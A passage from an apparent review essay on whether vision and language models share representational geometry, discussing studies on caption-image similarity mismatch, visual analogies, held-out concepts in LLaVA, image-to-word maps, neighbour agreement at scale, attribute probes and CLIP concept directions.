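Photos and captions often violate this. In one example from COCO, two photos of small birds have captions with a similarity of 0.97, but the photos themselves have a similarity of −0.06. In about 2% of COCO pairs, the two similarities differ by more than 0.4. Gideoni and colleagues summarised such differences by their root mean square, using the mismatch between two text models (0.05) as the unit:

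| Models compared | Relative mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two DINOv3 image models | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch of 3.3 to differences in what images and text contain. But two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, differ more than three times as much as DINOv3 and the text model do. The measure must therefore depend on something besides the kind of data. CLIP's narrow cones are a likely cause, because they raise all similarities together. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling should remove much of this effect, and Bangachev and colleagues found that doing so consistently increased agreement between models. The models in the first two rows also come from the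 same families, which makes the baseline unusually low.

Unequal similarities also rule out only maps that preserve distances. Suppose an image model gives colour twice the weight of object type, and a text model does the reverse. With one coordinate each for red, green, bus and apple, the vectors are:

| Object | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
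| Red bus | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| Green apple | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 2) |

In the image model, the red apple has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the red bus and 0.2 with the green apple. In the text model, these numbers are swapped, so the red apple's nearest neighbour is the green apple instead of the red bus. Yet halving the colour coordinates and doubling the others turns every image vector into the matching text vector. Comparing similarities would not reveal this exact linear map.

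### Visual analogies

Gideoni and colleagues therefore also tested whether analogies between words hold between pictures. They started from a standard set of word analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", and downloaded about five to ten images for each concept from Wikimedia Commons. They left out groups such as plurals, where both words would have nearly the same pictures. The resulting dataset, VisLingA, has 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts.

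A concept's image vector was the average of the vectors for its images. A model solved an analogy if the right concept was among the ten nearest to the result of the usual vector arithmetic. Every text model solved more than 75% of the analogies, and every vision model solved less than 45%. Random guessing would solve about 1.3%. CLIP's image encoders did best among the vision models and its text encoders did worst among the text models, probably because joint training makes the two kinds of encoder more alike.

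Many of these analogies have no visual counterpart. The concepts include "unreasonable", "smartest" and many countries and cities. A photo of a street in Banjul does not show that the city is the capital of the Gambia, whereas writers often mention a capital and its country together in similar ways. Gideoni and colleagues also suggest that abstract concepts and place names are hard to capture in images. The result shows that image vectors lack many relations found in text, but it does not measure how well they preserve visible relations, such as the one between a young animal and its parent.

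The analogy test also cannot settle whether an exact linear map exists, because that depends on exact linear relations, and analogies in trained embeddings hold only approximately. In a space of 768 dimensions, a size vision models commonly use, 746 concept vectors will normally be linearly independent. The image vectors then have no exact linear relations that a map must preserve, so a linear map can send them to any word vectors, even random ones. A better test is whether a map fitted to some concepts also works for others.

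### Concepts missing from the paired data

Gideoni and colleagues ran a test of this kind on vision-language models. They connected a vision model that could recognise zebras to a language model that could describe them, but removed zebras from the data used to train the connection. They also removed other concepts, including bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. They filtered out captions that named a removed concept and images that CLIP scored as likely to show one.

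The two small models kept the vision and language models frozen and trained only the parts that connected them. The third was a version of LLaVA with seven billion parameters, whose image encoder had learned to classify photos without captions. The table shows how often each model identified the removed concepts in new photos:

| Model | Concepts removed | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
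| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More complex connections hardly helped. The small captioning model identified 1.2% of the removed concepts with a linear layer, 2.0% with a nonlinear network and 2.2% with an attention layer.

LLaVA's higher score may be partly due to examples that the filter missed. An early version of the filter missed about 20 examples with the spelling "tooth brush", and LLaVA then recognised toothbrushes much more often. Models trained with a stricter image filter scored about half as high. Longer answers do not explain the higher score, since LLaVA still reached 19.6% when it had to name only the main object.

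This failure is strong evidence that a connection trained on some concepts does not automatically extend to others. But it does not prove that the two geometries are incompatible, because fitting a linear map requires examples that cover every relevant direction. If zebras were the only concept that varied along some direction in the image vectors, training on the remaining captions could not determine where that direction should go in the language model, even if a perfect map existed. Mikolov and colleagues had 5,000 word pairs for vectors with at most 800 dimensions. COCO, which supplied the training data for the small models, has labels for only 80 kinds of object, although its captions mention more.

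The scoring was also strict, because an answer counted only if it named the concept. LLaVA described one pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust" and one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". Both answers described much of the appearance correctly, so the connection had transferred some visual information about concepts absent from its training data.

Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose encoders agreed more with the language model, by Huh and colleagues' measure, tended to do better on four benchmarks of common visual failures, but the correlation was close to zero on two reasoning benchmarks. Gideoni and colleagues note that they have not shown that improving the agreement would reduce the failures.

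### Approximate maps from images to words

Fitting an approximate map to more concepts can help it extend to new ones. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) compared vision models with separately trained language models. For each concept, they averaged the vision model's vectors over many photos and the language model's vectors over many Wikipedia sentences. They then fitted an orthogonal map, which can only rotate and reflect, to 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest.

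With the best pair of models, the map put the right word among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates, for 64% of the test concepts. Random guessing, a map based only on word length and frequency, and a map between shuffled vectors each did so for less than 1%. The nearest word was the right one for only about one concept in 20. For photos of carabiners, for example, the four nearest words were "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver" and "socket wrench", and "carabiner" was fifth.

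These numbers help explain the failure on zebras and pizzas. A map that usually finds the right region of the vocabulary but rarely the exact word would produce descriptions such as "round pie" and score close to zero on naming.

Li and colleagues got their best result with a vision model trained on labelled photos, and the labels may have pushed its vectors towards categories that also matter in language. But a vision model trained only to fill in missing parts of images also reached over 50% on the same test with a large language model. Larger language models also matched the vision models better. These matches relied on known pairs, and all the methods that tried to align the two spaces without them failed.

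Words with several senses were harder to match to images. The right word was among the nearest 100 for 57% of words with one meaning but only 25% of those with four or more. A word's vector averages over its senses, so it may lie far from the photos of any one of them. This may also explain why frequent words, which tend to have more senses, matched images worse than rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models and instead found better agreement on frequent words. Models trained on text merge the same senses, so ambiguity should reduce their agreement less.

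### Coarse and fine agreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original evidence does not support the idea that approximate agreement could become exact as models improve, because Huh and colleagues compared neighbours among only 1,024 image–caption pairs. The ten nearest neighbours then make up about 1% of the pairs, and two models can agree on them because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a photo of a car might be nearest to a photo of another car in the same pose, while its caption might be nearest to a caption about the same model of car.

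Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million items. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that an image model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower figure is still far above chance, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop. Agreement between images and text remained stable when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection.

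Agreement between language models and vision models also no longer rises with every measure of language model strength. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models' agreement with an image model levelled off when they ranked the language models by reasoning and knowledge tests, but the upward trend partly continued when they ranked them by text prediction.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had corrected measures of convergence for model size. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. According to Koepke and colleagues, those neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the collection, so the remaining agreement was coarse.

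To locate the shared structure, Koepke and colleagues compared image vectors and caption vectors for ImageNet photos. They ranked all pairs of photos by similarity, once by image and once by caption, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest eigenmodes of each set of vectors, and fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker modes. The weaker modes contained more than noise, because two models of the same kind continued to agree as these modes were added. The stronger agreement between images and captions in the top modes resembles the pattern in word embeddings, where the strongest modes usually encode broad distinctions.

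Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Agreement improved as captions lengthened to 100–250 words, but then levelled off well below the agreement between two image models. Images and text mostly share coarse structure, but they also share some fine structure. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between images and captions reached 77–85% of the agreement between image models, compared with 51–58% across the whole collection.

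Another weakness of the nearest-neighbour test is that many captions can fit one image, and many images can fit one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added captions or images for the same items, the scores fell even though the models had not changed. As the example of the red apple shows, nearest neighbours can also differ when two models give different weights to the same attributes.

### Shared attributes

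Linear probes avoid this last problem because they can reweight the vectors. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained probes for 278 attributes of 1,854 kinds of object, such as "is green", "is eaten" and "grows on trees". They tested each probe on kinds of object that it had not seen in training. The score below is the F1 score minus the score expected from guessing with the right frequency:

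| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, image encoder | Images with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 |
| CLIP, image encoder | Images with captions | 48.4 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 |
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 |
| Untrained image encoder | None | 15.4 |

Image models did about as well as language models even on attributes that are not visible, such as an object's function. But a probe may detect a related category instead of the attribute itself. For example, a probe for sweetness may detect food, because most things that taste sweet are food, and food is easy to recognise in a picture. Probes in all the trained models did better on attributes whose examples mostly belonged to one broad category.

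These results show that image and text vectors contain much of the same information in linearly readable form. However, Oneata and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each attribute in each model, so the results do not show that the information is arranged in the same way in both spaces.

Bangachev and colleagues compared attributes more directly. They assume that an object's vector is a noisy weighted sum of a few attribute directions, and that all models share the same attributes but differ in their directions and weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's vectors to estimate which attributes are active. The sparse features often agreed better between images and text than the original vectors did. This supports the idea that models can share attributes even when they assign different overall similarities to the same objects.

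### Concept directions inside CLIP

CLIP learns by matching images with captions, so its image and text representations should share more structure than those of two separately trained models. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, used sparse autoencoders to find concept directions in CLIP and three other vision-language models. Nearly all of the heavily used concepts were active almost exclusively for either images or text.

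Many of these directions barely distinguish images from text. A sparse autoencoder can still make them look specific to one or the other, because it keeps only the strongest concepts for each input. If captions score between 0.3 and 0.7 along some direction and images score between 0.2 and 0.6, the two ranges mostly overlap, but a cutoff of 0.6 would make the concept active only for captions. An apparent separation into image concepts and text concepts can therefore come partly from the method and partly from the modality gap.

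To find concepts that connect images and text, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for each pair of concepts:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Here $z_i^{\text{image}}$ is the activity of concept *i* for an image, $z_j^{\text{text}}$ is the activity of concept *j* for its caption, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the concepts' directions. The score is high only if the two concepts are active for matching images and captions and have similar directions. High-scoring pairs linked related visual and verbal concepts, often in groups with several of each.

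The most heavily used concepts are reliable enough for this kind of analysis. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, the 512 most used directions had a stability of 0.92, where 1 means identical across runs. Stability across all 4,096 directions was only 0.16, so a rare concept found in a single run may be an accident of training. The method is therefore better suited to common distinctions than to fine ones.

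### Word meaning learned from images alone

A vision model can also learn relations between words without captions, if the words appear in its training images. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names, plus some made-up words, on 96 background photos. They took the vector of each image, subtracted the vector of the same photo with a scrambled patch in place of the word, and averaged the differences to get a vector for each word that depended little on the background.

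In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of countries had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% for a CLIP model and none or almost none for the older DINOv2 models. Spelling does not explain this, since an untrained network found only 2% of the capitals. The two DINOv3 models found only 6% and 10% of synonyms, while language models given the same words as text found about 70%.

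Word vectors in these models also pointed towards pictures of the things they name. For more than half of 200 class names, the smaller of the two DINOv3 models ranked the right ImageNet class first among 1,000. Gjølbye and colleagues did not fit any map between words and pictures, so this link was already present in the model's space. The larger model did considerably worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

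DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which may contain text. The model could have learned that "Germany" and "Berlin" belong together from seeing both words in the same image, much as word2vec learns from words in the same sentence. Gjølbye and colleagues could not determine whether the relations came from this text or from the surrounding scenes. The result shows that a model can learn which city is a country's capital without captions, but it may still need text within the images.

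It also helps explain the low scores for visual analogies. A vision model can encode the relation between countries and capitals when the input is a printed name, even if the relation is not visible in photos of the places. However, adding the typical difference between a country and its capital to a country's embedding did not find the capital more often than looking for the words nearest to the country.

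Learning from scenes also gives word vectors some information that word co-occurrence does not. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), Frank, Tan and colleagues trained word vectors by matching speech to video frames from cameras worn by 48 children. Similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.31 with adults' judgments of how related two nouns are, compared with 0.45 for word2vec vectors trained on the same speech. The vectors learned from video still correlated with the judgments after Frank and colleagues controlled for the word2vec similarities.
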